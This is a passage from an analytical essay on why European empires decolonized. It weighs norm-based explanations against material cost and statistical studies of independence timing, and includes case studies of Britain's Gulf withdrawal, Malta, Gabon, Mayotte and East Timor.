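Crawford also argues that European states could have crushed the revolts, so weakness alone does not explain why they gave up their colonies. In her view, their own societies would no longer accept the methods, which would have exposed the states to accusations of genocide. The chapter opens with a German commander's promise to destroy rebellious African tribes by "shedding rivers of blood", a policy no European government could have announced in 1955. His troops largely carried it out in South West Africa from 1904.

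Ethical restraint still left governments able to use a great deal of force, as Britain did in Kenya and France in Algeria. Both armies were winning, but both countries left anyway. Restraint was decisive only if even harsher methods would have kept Kenya and Algeria under European rule, at a burden London and Paris were willing to bear. That is possible, but nobody can observe it. The restraint is easier to see in the political damage that French torture and the deaths at Hola caused afterwards.

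Crawford also draws on the case of South Africa, which governed South West Africa under a League mandate but never annexed it. She attributes this to the strength of ethical arguments. Drieschová replies that South Africa was then a British dominion and that Britain would not have welcomed annexation. Crawford also uses moral restraint to explain why South Africa did not use nuclear weapons against the territory's independence movement. This is weak evidence, because a nuclear weapon is of little use against scattered guerrillas and using one would have brought enormous retaliation, diplomatic or worse. The United Nations sanctions on South Africa are more persuasive evidence, since member states gave up trade they wanted. But Drieschová points out that the United Nations never imposed sanctions on Russia or China, which had vetoes in the Security Council.

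More broadly, Drieschová objects that Crawford's theory is hard to disprove. When Marxists point out that rich countries went on exploiting their former colonies, Crawford answers that this is a fairly new problem and that ethical arguments against it have not had time to form. Crawford could give the same answer about any injustice that lasted. Drieschová also thinks that Crawford neglects the superpowers' interest in discrediting empires they did not own, and the possibility that French voters tired of Algeria because they had become less willing to die for the state.

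Drieschová gives ethics a more limited role. In her view, ethical arguments determine what a democratic government can no longer get away with, and material interests determine what it does within those limits. Her account fits the evidence from Kenya and Algeria better than Crawford's, though it does not show how much the limits contributed to the decision to leave.

### Choosing among norms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gives a reason to doubt that norms restrain powerful states very much. International norms contradict one another and no authority decides which one applies, so a strong state picks the norm that suits its interests. In a passage that Reus-Smit quotes, Krasner writes that rulers can "select among strategies that deploy normative as well as material resources".

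Colonial powers could defend their rule with parts of the UN Charter. Although the Charter endorsed the self-determination of peoples, it also described colonies as a sacred trust and barred the United Nations from interfering in a country's domestic affairs. France cited this last rule over Algeria, and Portugal did so by calling its colonies provinces.

Reus-Smit replies that contradictory norms help the weak more than the strong. Nobody can fix the meaning of words such as "peoples" or "human", and a large army doesn't help a state stop others from reinterpreting them. In the early 1950s, a few poor countries turned a right of European nations into a right of everyone by working through committees that the great powers had not thought dangerous.

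Both claims can be true, because Krasner describes how governments find excuses and Reus-Smit how they run out of them. By 1960 fewer excuses were left. Five European colonial powers abstained rather than vote against a text that condemned what they were doing. Even Portugal conceded something by not defending colonial rule as such, but it still fought in Angola a few months later, as Krasner would expect. Krasner need not think that norms are empty, either. Keohane, in *Stephen Krasner*, reads him as an implicit theorist of norms who takes ideas and identity seriously.

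### Reasons given after the decision

A sceptic could also reply that governments decide first and justify themselves afterwards. Attlee did something like this when he presented Britain's weakness in India to Parliament as progress towards self-government. If other governments did the same, anticolonial language would have become more common as the empires ended even if it influenced no decisions.

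Crawford answers that justification is a necessary part of politics. Even people who use brute force explain why it was wise or necessary, because forcing others to comply over a long period takes a lot of resources and persuading them takes fewer. So an insincere argument can matter if the speaker needs an audience to accept it. Reus-Smit likewise calls the new states' appeal to human rights an "immensely rational strategy" and doesn't claim that they were always sincere.

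This shows that a government needs some justification, but not that the available justifications changed its policy, since a minister who had decided in 1955 that Britain should stay in Kenya could still find a justification for staying.

Better evidence comes from the effort governments put into contesting treaties and resolutions. Western states fought to limit the application of human rights treaties in the colonies, and Macmillan appealed personally to Eisenhower over a resolution with no legal force. They evidently expected public condemnation to harm them. The debates at the United Nations cannot show how much this influenced the decision to leave, because a minister who was ashamed of the empire might have made much the same speech as one whose government could no longer afford it. That question requires private records, and historians who have used them, such as Hyam and Peden, disagree.

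## Statistical studies of when colonies became independent

Some sociologists have compared many territories over long periods, looking for conditions that made independence more likely in one year than in another.

### How event-history analysis works

Event-history analysis estimates how conditions change the chance of an event, such as independence, in a given year. To study decolonization, a researcher builds a dataset with one row for each colony in each year. Kenya's rows end with 1963, the year it became independent. Each row records whether independence came that year and the conditions at the time, such as whether the colony had a nationalist party.

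The years in which a colony did not become independent matter as much as the year in which it did. Most colonies had a nationalist organization by the time they became independent, but this is weak evidence that the organizations mattered unless colonies with one became independent sooner than colonies without one.

The simplest measure is the hazard rate, the share of remaining colonies that became independent in a given year. By Our World in Data's count, Europeans held 75 colonies at the start of 1960 and 18 became independent that year, a rate of 24 per cent. During the 1950s, nine of about eighty became independent, or roughly 1 per cent a year.

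To estimate what raises or lowers the rate, researchers often use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. They then fit an equation of this form:

ln(odds) = constant + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a condition, such as the number of wars in the empire, and each *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data. Because the left side is a logarithm, one more unit of *x* multiplies the odds by e^*b*, where e is about 2.718. A coefficient of zero leaves the odds unchanged, and a negative one lowers them.

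### Period rather than age

In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, David Strang (1991) found that the rate at which colonies in the Western overseas empires became independent varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with how long a colony had existed. For example, England took Jamaica in 1655 and Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894, but both became independent in 1962. This finding conflicts with an old maxim, which Strang repeats in his encyclopedia entry *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, that colonies are like fruit that falls from the tree when it is ripe. If the maxim were right, a colony's chance of independence should rise with its age.

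Strang inferred that the main causes lay outside the colonies: the presence of a dominant power, which may prefer open world markets to closed empires; anticolonial political discourse; and diffusion, the spread of independence from one colony to others. According to Wimmer and Feinstein's summary in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010), his earlier study from 1990, which covered 1870 to 1987, found that decolonization sped up after the United Nations declaration of 1960 and that countries with strong navies were less likely to lose their colonies.

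The result is good evidence against the ripe-fruit theory but weaker evidence that the causes were external. The Depression cut export prices in both old and new colonies, and the Second World War brought shortages and inflation to both. Even if these shocks led to independence through their effects inside each colony, its timing would still depend on the period.

Strang notes in an encyclopedia entry that almost all decolonization happened in two waves, one in the Americas between the 1770s and the 1820s and the other in the mid-twentieth century. This also limits what five centuries of data can show about global causes. A dominant power, anticolonial language and a run of successful examples were all present after 1945, and their effects are hard to separate with only one other wave for comparison.

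Strang also argues in *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* that popular sovereignty in the ruling country undermines its empire. He adds in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) that governments did not want to extend full membership to their colonial subjects, and found it "unappetizing" to crush movements built on European models. Wimmer and Feinstein, however, did not find that the dependencies of democratic states were more likely to become nation-states. Their study adds the Habsburg, Ottoman and Soviet empires and countries that were never colonies, so it does not exactly repeat Strang's.

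### 145 territories since 1816

Wimmer and Feinstein followed 145 of today's countries from 1816 until each became a nation-state. By 2001, 139 of them had done so. They count a country as a nation-state once it controls its own foreign policy and has a constitution that bases the state on a nation of equal citizens. A dictatorship qualifies if the dictator claims to rule in the people's name.

This outcome is broader than decolonization, because it includes changes of regime in countries such as Japan and Russia. Wimmer and Feinstein also left out most countries smaller than 20,000 square kilometres, including Jamaica, Trinidad and many other islands. Few of these could have forced Britain to leave, so they are among the places where a change in what rulers thought acceptable is most likely to have mattered.

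Wimmer and Feinstein think nation-states appear when power shifts towards nationalists, whether because the nationalists have organized or because war has weakened their rulers. The table shows the main results from their preferred model. The last column, calculated from the coefficients, shows how much each condition multiplies the yearly odds of a nation-state appearing when the others stay the same.

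| Condition | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The territory has a national organization | 1.087 | 2.97 |
| Each further ten years since the first one began | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Each war in the territory in the previous year | 0.481 | 1.62 |
| Each war elsewhere in the empire in the previous year | 0.297 | 1.35 |
| Each new nation-state in the same empire in the past five years | 0.124 | 1.13 |
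| Each new nation-state among the neighbours in the past five years | 0.512 | 1.67 |

A national organization roughly triples the odds of independence. If a colony without one has a 1 per cent chance of independence each year, a similar colony that has just founded one has a chance of about 2.9 per cent. Over ten years, the first colony's chance is about 10 per cent and the second's is about 26 per cent. A war elsewhere in the empire raises the odds by about a third.

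The effects multiply the odds of independence. For a colony whose national organization is twenty years old, in an empire that is fighting one war elsewhere and has recently lost two other colonies, the coefficients add up to 1.087 + 0.14 + 0.297 + 0.248 = 1.772. Its odds are therefore nearly six times those of a colony with none of these conditions. A yearly chance of 1 per cent becomes between 5 and 6 per cent.

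These are averages over nearly two centuries, and some of them change when Wimmer and Feinstein look only at the years after 1914. Wars elsewhere in the empire still raise the odds of independence, by about 27 per cent, but wars in the territory itself no longer have a statistically clear effect. That fits Kenya and Malaya, where Britain defeated the rebels and left anyway, and where the revolts probably influenced policy across the empire as much as in the colonies themselves.

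The ruler's strength also matters less after 1914. Wimmer and Feinstein measured it with an index of each state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. Over the whole period, each extra percentage point lowered a dependency's yearly odds of independence by about 5 per cent. After 1914 the estimate is only about half as large and of borderline significance. This fits poorly with explanations based on Europe's material decline, since much of that decline came after 1914. But the index may be a poor measure of the decline, because it leaves out debt and currency reserves, which were what worried the British Treasury.

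No empire differs significantly from the others once the model takes these conditions into account. Politics in the ruling country may still have made a difference. The estimated odds of independence for Portuguese territories are less than a third of those for French ones, but there were too few Portuguese territories for a precise figure.

Most of the conditions in the table could work through either ideas or material pressure. A new nation-state next door gives nationalists an example to copy and can also give them a base and an ally. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest that the wars in Kenya and Malaya made Britain less willing to hold on to its empire, which helped speed up Ghana's independence. If so, Britain could have been short of troops or tired of fighting, and the data do not distinguish the two. Wars unrelated to nationalism also raised the odds of independence, so the result does not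 come only from nationalists who fought their way to it.

### Literacy and railways

The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that people who read the same newspapers and books in their own language come to imagine themselves as a nation. If he was right, nation-states should be more likely to form where more adults can read. In one version of Wimmer and Feinstein's model, however, a literacy rate ten percentage points higher is associated with about 15 per cent lower odds of a nation-state forming. They do not rely on this result because it disappears when they represent time differently. They also found no link between literacy and the founding of national organizations once they allowed for differences between continents.

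Their explanation is that governments could teach people to read without making them nationalists. Communist states in Eastern Europe and colonial governments in Africa promoted literacy long before nation-states appeared there, and may have persuaded readers, at least for a time, to see themselves as workers of the world or subjects of the king. If so, what people read and who controlled it may have mattered more than how many could read.

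Poor data could also hide an effect. Censuses were rare before the 1870s, so Wimmer and Feinstein had to estimate values for many years between a few known figures. Literacy is also a rough measure of exposure to political ideas, since people could hear them without reading, as thousands of railwaymen did when Ibrahima Sarr argued for equality at meetings. But Bhavnani and Jha found a similar result with better data on Indian districts.

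Railways, the study's measure of industrialization, had no clear effect either. Latin American countries became nation-states before they had industry, and many African ones did so with very little, while the industrialized Soviet republics did so only in 1991. This counts against the idea that economic development produces nation-states by itself. The study did not measure strikes, debt or export prices, so it doesn't test explanations based on them.

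### What the time trend leaves unexplained

The study cannot show whether a worldwide norm helped to end the empires. Such a norm is the same for every colony in a given year, and so are many material conditions, such as the strength of the United States or the aftermath of a world war. The method compares colonies whose conditions differ, so it can hardly separate two causes that affect them all equally at the same time.

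Suppose a norm against empire and a shortage of money both began in 1945 and affected every colony equally. From that year on, the norm adds *b* to the log odds of independence and the shortage adds *c*. If the log odds rose by 1.5 in 1945, then *b* + *c* = 1.5, but the norm could account for all of the rise, half of it or none. Adding another hundred colonies would not separate the two effects, because all of them would have experienced both changes.

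Wimmer and Feinstein could not measure much of what changed between 1816 and 2001, so their model includes a smooth curve that lets the odds rise and fall over the years to account for those changes. The curve is roughly flat until the Second World War and then climbs steeply. It absorbs most of the effect of any common cause behind the surge after 1945.

Wimmer and Feinstein tried to measure the global spread of the nation-state by counting the nation-states already in the world. This count correlates at 0.91 and 0.95 with the two parts of the curve, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Its estimated coefficient was −0.025, which, taken literally, would mean that each new nation-state made the next one less likely. They call this result "substantially meaningless" because the count and the curve overlap so much. Strang had found a positive effect of global spread in 1991, but Wimmer and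 Feinstein report that it does not hold when the years after 1955 are excluded.

In their abstract, they nevertheless say that the worldwide dominance of the nation-state does not predict individual cases well, and suggest that this dominance may be a result of the spread of nation-states rather than its cause. That may be true, but the estimate is meaningless and so is not evidence for it. They show more convincingly that nation-states spread within empires and between neighbours even before 1915, when pressure from world opinion was much weaker. Local imitation can therefore spread nation-states without a strong global norm, although such a norm could have added to its effect later.

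A second test avoids the problem by using a measure that differed between territories, the number of international organizations to which each ruling state belonged. Territories whose rulers belonged to more organizations were not clearly more likely to become nation-states. But Wimmer and Feinstein gave every colony the same figure as its ruler, so this test also cannot distinguish Senegal from Algeria, both ruled by France. Membership is also a poor sign that a state accepted the norm, since Britain and France belonged to many organizations while they still had empires. A better test would use a measure that differed between colonies of the same empire in the same year, such as how closely the United Nations supervised them.

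The model leaves most of the post-war surge unexplained. In another version of it, Wimmer and Feinstein replaced the curve with separate estimates for each period. The odds in 1956–65 were nearly fourteen times those in 1931–45, even for territories with the same number of wars and recent examples, equally old national organizations and equally strong rulers. By comparison, founding a national organization triples the odds.

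Wimmer and Feinstein note that the surge in independence could reflect the United Nations, American power, a growing world economy that made small states more viable, or the falling popularity of empire in Britain and France. They also point out that Britain and France planned their withdrawal from much of Africa and in the end supported it. Their theory is about who had the power to win, and it does not predict that a ruler would choose not to use its power. Reus-Smit attributes that unwillingness to lost legitimacy, while others attribute it to cost.

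### Before and after December 1960

One way to look for a norm's effect is to see whether colonies became independent faster after the United Nations declared against colonialism in December 1960. The tripled rate that Reus-Smit cites seems to show that they did, but the comparison depends on how one treats 1960, because all of that year's new states became independent before the vote. The table uses counts from Our World in Data. Its last column is approximate for the two longer periods because the number of remaining colonies fell during them.

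| Period | Colonies at the start | Became independent | Average per year | Yearly chance for each remaining colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 84 | 9 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1960 | 75 | 18 | 18 | 24% |
| 1961–69 | 57 | 26 | 2.9 | 7% |

The average number of new states per year rises only from 2.5 before the declaration to 2.9 after it if 1960 is counted with the earlier years, as it should be given the dates. Leaving 1960 out makes the average triple, from 0.9 to 2.9, and counting it with the later years makes the average rise almost fivefold, from 0.9 to 4.4.

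In Africa the number per year actually fell. Nineteen African colonies became independent in the four years from 1957 to 1960, and thirteen in the six years after that. (Strang's encyclopedia entry gives 33 for the decade rather than 32, perhaps because it includes white-ruled Rhodesia.)

The number of new states per year slightly understates the declaration's possible effect, because fewer colonies remained after it. If 1960 is counted in the earlier period, each remaining colony's yearly chance of independence rose from about 3 per cent to about 7 per cent. The declaration may have contributed to that increase, but it cannot explain the 24 per cent chance in 1960. The new states also influenced the declaration, since most of those that became independent in 1960 joined the United Nations in time to vote on it.

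Strang's 1990 finding that decolonization sped up after the declaration needs the same check. In yearly data, if the variable for the declaration begins in 1960 rather than 1961, eighteen independences that came before the declaration are counted as coming after it. The norm behind the declaration could still have influenced governments before the vote.

Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, tries to explain the rise from 36 sovereign states in 1820 to 195 in 2020. He combines world income per head, literacy and human rights into an index of development. When he controls for this index, the steady upward trend in the number of states is no longer statistically significant, but a jump after 1960 remains. He attributes the jump to decolonization and changing international norms.

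This is weak evidence about causes. Papanikos has only one observation per decade for the whole world, 21 in all, so he can't show that the territories that developed were the ones that became independent. Many African colonies were still very poor in 1960. Human rights may also have improved because colonial rule ended, which would make part of his index a result of independence. Decolonization cannot explain the jump in new states, because it largely consists of that jump. Papanikos warns that his results do not establish causes. They agree with Wimmer and Feinstein's on one point, that something changed around 1960 that the measured variables do not capture.

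### Whether nationalism came first

Hiers and Wimmer (2013), in *Is nationalism the cause or consequence of the end of empire?*, tested whether nationalists appeared only when an empire was already falling apart by checking the order of events in most of the world since 1816. In the overwhelming majority of cases, people had founded nationalist organizations before their territory passed from an empire to a nation-state. They also found no sign that an empire's retreat from one territory inspired new nationalist organizations in its other territories. Nationalist mobilization still made the change to a nation-state more likely after they accounted for other causes, including war.

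They then examined the collapses of the Ottoman, Habsburg, French, British, Portuguese and Soviet empires, and concluded that nationalist movements played an important part in all six. However, a few territories, including the Central Asian republics and some African countries, became independent without much earlier agitation for it.

This makes it hard to treat nationalism merely as a by-product of collapse, but it explains less about timing. Indians founded Congress in 1885, 62 years before independence. If Congress is the organization in the data, Wimmer and Feinstein's coefficients imply that its age made India's yearly odds of independence about four and a half times those of a territory with no such organization. The ratio was almost as high in 1935, so it cannot explain why Britain left in 1947.

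In *Rethinking the End of Empire*, the political scientist Lynn Tesser questions whether these organizations and protests were nationalist at all. She distinguishes nationalism, which can include a demand for recognition within an empire, from what she calls nation-statism, the demand for a separate state for one nation. She argues that before independence most activists and ordinary protesters did not consistently want such a state. Many wanted equal pay, imperial citizenship or more local power, and she objects to grouping all of this as "nationalist mobilization".

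Wimmer and Feinstein's rules leave them open to this criticism. To count as a national organization, a group needed formal members, leadership posts that did not depend on one individual, and a claim to represent the nation in whose name the territory was later governed. It did not have to seek independence, so Congress would qualify even in its early years, when it mainly asked for more Indians in government. The rules also require researchers to know the eventual outcome. A party that claimed to represent a federation of French West Africa would presumably not count as a national organization for Senegal, because no such federation survived.

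If Tesser is right, the tripled odds may be due more to organization than to belief in the nation-state. An organization can run a strike without asking for a separate state, as the railwaymen's union did.

Tesser also argues that officials in the ruling countries often mistook various kinds of unrest for nationalism and responded by recognizing new states. On this view, the officials' belief that they faced nationalism could be decisive even if few protesters were nationalists. Tesser adds in Lima's interview *Rethinking the End of the Empire and the Birth of the Nation* (2025) that the great powers decided which states to recognize, so activists had a reason to describe themselves as a nation. Nationalist speeches in the year before independence are therefore poor evidence that nationalism caused it.

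Tesser's evidence has limits, some of which she acknowledges. It is hard to know what people privately wanted under a government that punished dissent. Her emphasis on great-power rivalry also fits some regions better than others. In *Identity, Contingency, and Interaction* (2019), she found that the great powers usually mattered more than nationalist mobilization in Latin America, the Balkans, Anatolia, and Central and Eastern Europe. In the interview, she says that superpower competition usually mattered less in the overseas colonies than the world wars had elsewhere. For Asia, she emphasizes the British-led reconquest of 1945, which led people who might have accepted autonomy to seek separation.

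Tesser's most serious criticism of the statistics is that independence came in bursts, so the new states are not separate cases. The fourteen French colonies that became independent in 1960 had the same ruler and largely followed the same policy. Wimmer and Feinstein adjusted their margins of error for similarities between years in the same territory, but not for the possibility that fourteen territories depended on one decision in Paris. They also measured every condition a year before the event, so a colony that followed its neighbour within months does not count as imitating it. By their measure, only about three French territories (Morocco, Tunisia and Guinea) had recently become independent when 1960 began, which would raise the odds for the rest by less than half. Tesser proposes treating each regional burst as a single case. That is more realistic, but it leaves only a handful of cases,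 too few to compare their causes statistically.

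## Cases in which the causes come apart

When most of French Africa became independent in 1960, colonial wars were expensive, nationalists had built parties, and world opinion had turned against empire. Because these causes arrived together, studying more colonies from the same years does little to separate their effects. We can learn more from a territory where one cause was present and another was missing, even if the territory was small and unusual.

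### What a mixed case can test

Suppose only two things matter, a high cost of keeping a colony and a strong local demand for independence. The table gives the predictions of four simple theories about whether the ruling country leaves.

| Theory | High cost and demand | High cost only | Demand only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is the only cause | leaves | leaves | stays |
| Demand is the only cause | leaves | stays | leaves |
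| Either is enough | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Both are necessary | leaves | stays | stays |

All four theories predict the same result when both causes are present. A single colony with a high cost but no demand rules out two of the theories, whatever the outcome. A colony with demand but no high cost then distinguishes between the remaining two.

In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) argues that without experiments, researchers can test whether one thing caused another in only two ways. They can look for real cases that resemble the one being studied but lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it and argue from general principles and known facts about what would have happened. Scholars who list several causes that were all present have done neither, a habit Fearon calls "loading up" explanatory factors. To claim that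 cost mattered more than nationalism, they would need to imagine two cases, one with the cost but not the nationalism and one with the nationalism but not the cost.

A comparison of two real cases can mislead if they also differ in some cause that nobody has noticed. An imagined case fails if removing the supposed cause would also have changed something else that affected the outcome. Fearon calls the requirement that everything else could have stayed the same "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He expects small causes, such as a policy decision, to meet this requirement more easily than big ones such as nationalism. It is fairly easy to imagine the British cabinet choosing a different date for leaving Kenya, but a Kenya without nationalism would also have had different parties, different unions and probably no Mau Mau.

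### The Gulf states, 1968–71

Britain protected Bahrain, Qatar and the seven small Trucial States (now the United Arab Emirates) under a series of treaties, and left their ruling families considerable freedom at home. The states were never formally colonies. In January 1968 Britain announced that its forces would leave by the end of 1971. Both the rulers and the United States wanted them to stay.

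Some of the rulers offered to help pay for British troops in the Gulf. Reuters' *Sheikhs Make Offer to U.K* relayed British press reports that Sheikh Zaid of Abu Dhabi and others had proposed £25 million a year. According to one newspaper, this would cover all the troops' support costs, even at double their earlier strength. Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords that the offers were general and that "no figure was mentioned" (Hansard, 1968). The government declined the offers. In the Commons, the Conservative Nigel Fisher argued that Britain's only reason for leaving was financial and would disappear if the beneficiaries paid (Hansard, 1968).

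Fisher was in effect proposing a test of the cost explanation. Britain's refusal of the rulers' money counts against the idea that it left the Gulf to save the local expense, but not against the idea that it could no longer afford a worldwide military role. Chalfont answered that a force in the Gulf needed backing in men and equipment that Britain could not provide after 1971, even with the rulers' money. Labour had capped defence spending at £2,000 million a year in 1964 prices, and £25 million was little more than 1 per cent of that. The offer would not have paid for the ships, aircraft and reserves based elsewhere on which the troops in the Gulf depended. Whether cost explains the withdrawal therefore depends on how much of the navy's spending is attributed to the Gulf, a problem that also arises with the cruisers in older accounts of imperial costs.

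The Treasury had doubted for years that the troops were worth their cost, an argument Simon Smith traces in *Britain's Decision to Withdraw from the Persian Gulf*. In 1963 one official cited an estimate that Britain's balance of payments could lose £200 million a year if Middle Eastern countries shut out British oil companies. He thought complete exclusion unlikely and said the loss might be £100 million or less. In 1964 officials put the annual cost of "defending" Middle Eastern oil at £190 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is foreign exchange and the other military spending. But if they are even roughly right, Britain was spending £190 million a year to avoid a loss of £100 million that might never happen, since the producing countries needed the revenue and would presumably go on selling.

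William Luce, Britain's senior official in the Gulf, called this reasoning "dangerously facile and naive" and expected the area to become "a jungle of smash-and-grab" if British troops left. The Treasury already had its figures in 1964, when the Foreign Office sided with Luce, so the figures alone did not determine the outcome.

Some of Britain's reasons for refusing the rulers' money had little to do with cost. Goronwy Roberts, another Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that control of the troops was one factor, because rulers who paid for them might expect to direct them. Denis Healey, the Defence Secretary, said on television that he did not want to be a kind of white slaver for Arab sheikhs. Yet Britain was then asking West Germany to pay more towards the British troops on the Rhine, and the Earl of Dundee asked in the Lords whether ministers thought Arabs too inferior to make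 a similar contribution. Chalfont denied it. The obvious difference is that Britain wanted to keep an army in Germany. Once ministers had decided that Britain's defence lay in Europe, a subsidy for the Gulf was, in one Treasury official's words, a "useful red herring".

The Gulf is a difficult case for explanations that depend on the loss of collaborators, because the local rulers who collaborated with Britain were asking it to stay. It is weaker evidence that nationalism did not matter, because the rulers' subjects had no vote on that request. In March 1965 a dispute over redundancies at Bahrain's oil company grew into wider protests, and British naval helicopters helped the local police put them down. Nationalism also affected the Gulf through Aden, the main British base in the region. Amid mounting violence there, Britain announced in February 1966 that it would give up the base. An official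 working party concluded in mid-1967 that no one really believed Britain could stay in the Gulf for long afterwards, and that its presence would be a "tempting target" for Arab nationalists.

The Gulf illustrates Fearon's difficulty with big causes. Without Arab nationalism, Britain would also have had a secure base at Aden and might well have stayed in the Gulf for some years. The withdrawal shows that Britain could leave a territory that had no strong independence movement of its own, but not that it would have left if there had been no such movements nearby.

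British domestic politics probably explains the date of the withdrawal from the Gulf. After devaluing the pound in November 1967, the government cut public spending, including on programmes its own supporters valued. It brought back prescription charges and postponed a rise in the school-leaving age. According to Smith, Shohei Sato and Tore Petersen argue that ministers gave up the Gulf to make these cuts acceptable to the Labour Party, rather than to save much money. Smith disagrees, because ministers had already decided in July 1967 to leave by the mid-1970s. They kept this secret, and in early November they sent Roberts to assure the rulers that Britain was staying. Two months later they sent him back with the new date. On Smith's account, devaluation brought the withdrawal forward by a few years but did not cause it.

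There is good evidence for the July decision, but a secret plan for the mid-1970s would have been easy to drop. The Conservatives intended to reverse the withdrawal if they won the next election, according to a file description in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Withdrawal of British forces from Persian Gulf*. If devaluation had not led to an announced date, they would have had nothing to reverse when they won in June 1970. TheyLkept to Labour's timetable, however, and by 1971 Conservative ministers were managing the rundown of the forces. This suggests the party in power made little difference by then, though it may have mattered more in 1968, when Britain could have stayed without changing course.

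Britain also did much to decide what replaced its rule. *Britain’s withdrawal from the gulf*, a Durham thesis, describes a federation of all nine states as Britain's main aim. The plan failed in July 1971, and Bahrain and Qatar became independent separately while the other seven states formed the United Arab Emirates. Britain kept much of its influence, and Hack notes that its close defence relationships with the states continued, although the rulers lost the guarantee they had offered to pay for.

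### Territories that asked to stay

In a few places a local government asked for closer ties with the metropole, which refused or would not pay the cost. In Malta, a British colony with a large naval dockyard, Dom Mintoff's Labour government proposed integration with Britain. Malta would send three members to the House of Commons and keep its own parliament for most domestic matters. In a referendum in February 1956, 77 per cent of those who voted approved. The opposition Nationalist Party had called for a boycott, and only 59 per cent of the electorate took part, so about 44 per cent of registered voters voted for the proposal.

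The British government accepted the plan in principle, although some Conservatives feared that other colonies would ask for seats too. The talks failed over money. Mintoff wanted a firm commitment to raise Maltese wages and social services to British levels, but Britain would not promise as much as he asked, or as soon. Britain was also cutting its defence spending, which threatened jobs at the dockyard, the island's largest employer. Mintoff resigned in April 1958 and began demanding independence, which Malta gained in 1964.

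Malta's case resembles what Lawrence found in the French empire, where movements turned to independence after France refused equality. It also supports Cooper's argument about the cost of equal citizenship more directly than French West Africa does, because fear of revolt can explain little of Britain's reluctance. Malta had only about 320,000 people, no guerrillas and no colonial war next door. The remaining explanations are the cost of equality and the precedent it might have set.

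The French constitution of 1958 allowed each overseas territory to keep its existing status, become a department of France or become a self-governing state within a new French Community. Gabon's leader, Léon M'ba, wanted Gabon to become a department. Louis Sanmarco, the governor who took the request to Paris, recalled in his memoirs that the minister responsible asked whether the Caribbean departments weren't already enough trouble, and told him that Gabon should have independence like everyone else. De Gaulle later told his minister Alain Peyrefitte that the Gabonese would have weighed on France like stones around the neck of a drowning man.

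Both stories were published decades later, and people may have embellished the wording as they retold them. But Gabon did join the Community instead, and it became independent in August 1960.

France could have afforded to make Gabon a department. Gabon had about 450,000 people, timber, manganese and some oil, and France was already paying for Réunion, an Indian Ocean department with more than 300,000 people and fewer resources. But Gabon could serve as a model for Senegal or Chad in a way that the four old colonies that became departments in 1946 hardly could. If the rest of French West and Equatorial Africa, with roughly 25 million people, followed Gabon's example, the expense that ministers had feared in 1956 would return.

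De Gaulle also seems to have thought that equatorial Africa was not French. If so, an idea helped to end French rule in Gabon, but it was not the idea that colonial rule is wrong. A government can leave a colony because it believes in the equality of peoples, or because it does not want the colony's people as equal citizens. Either way, the colony becomes independent, and the government can publicly appeal to self-determination. Counting anticolonial speeches or votes therefore cannot distinguish the two motives, but a request like M'ba's can, because it forces the government to choose.

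Cost and exclusion are harder to separate. France would have spent less on Gabonese citizens if it had thought they deserved less, but then they would not have been equal. France also had a cheaper way to get what it wanted. French troops restored M'ba to power after a coup in 1964, and French companies kept extracting Gabon's oil and minerals without France having to provide French social benefits to the Gabonese.

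France kept one territory against the wishes of most of the world. In December 1974 the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, voted overwhelmingly for independence, but on one of them, Mayotte, nearly two-thirds voted against. The General Assembly condemned France for splitting the archipelago, and Mayotte was poor and cost France far more than it returned. France still stayed, as most of the island's voters wanted, and made Mayotte a department in 2011. The island's small size must have helped, as small size had for the departments of 1946.

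### Where self-determination stopped

The integration that M'ba and Mintoff had asked for was compatible with the United Nations' rules as they developed. On 15 December 1960, the day after adopting Resolution 1514, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, which accepted integration with another state, on equal terms and by free choice, as one way to end colonial status. It also described the colonies that the rules covered as territories "geographically separate" from the country that ran them and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. Critics called this the salt-water test because in practice it meant land across the sea.

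The test left out peoples who lived inside a state's continuous borders, however they had come under its rule, such as Tibetans in China, Nagas in India, and Estonians and Uzbeks in the Soviet Union. Belgium had objected to this in the early 1950s, arguing that if the United Nations was going to supervise colonial powers, it should also supervise governments in Asia and the Americas that ruled indigenous peoples without their consent. Belgium was plainly trying to embarrass its critics, but they did not have a very good answer. Most new states contained several peoples and feared secession. Resolution 1514 condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's "territorial integrity", and when Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, only five governments recognized it.

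The restriction of self-determination to overseas colonies fits Krasner's view that states choose the norms that suit them. The governments that extended the norm to those colonies would also have lost the most if it had gone any further. The norm may still have had an effect where it applied. If anything, the restriction makes that effect easier to test, because we can compare peoples the norm covered with peoples it did not.

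European states had given up nearly all their large overseas colonies by 1975, while the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and China still rules Tibet. This contrast supports the norm as a cause, but land borders also make a material difference. A government can send troops and settlers to a neighboring region by rail, and it may fear for its own security if that region leaves.

Indonesia in 1999 is a closer comparison because one government faced several separatist movements at once. Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in December 1975. The United Nations never accepted the annexation and kept listing the territory as non-self-governing, but the Indonesian army stayed for more than twenty years. Then the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 ruined the economy and brought down President Suharto. His successor, B. J. Habibie, offered the East Timorese a vote, and in August 1999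 more than 78 per cent of them rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which led to independence. Aceh and Papua also had armed movements and bitter grievances, but the government offered them only autonomy.

The norm alone could not free East Timor, and Aceh remained part of Indonesia despite the crisis. The crisis seems to explain why Indonesia gave way in 1999, while the norm helps explain why it did so in East Timor rather than in Aceh or Papua. The comparison is imperfect because Aceh had natural gas and Papua had one of the world's largest gold and copper mines, which gave Jakarta a material reason to treat them differently from East Timor.

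### The Chagos Islands

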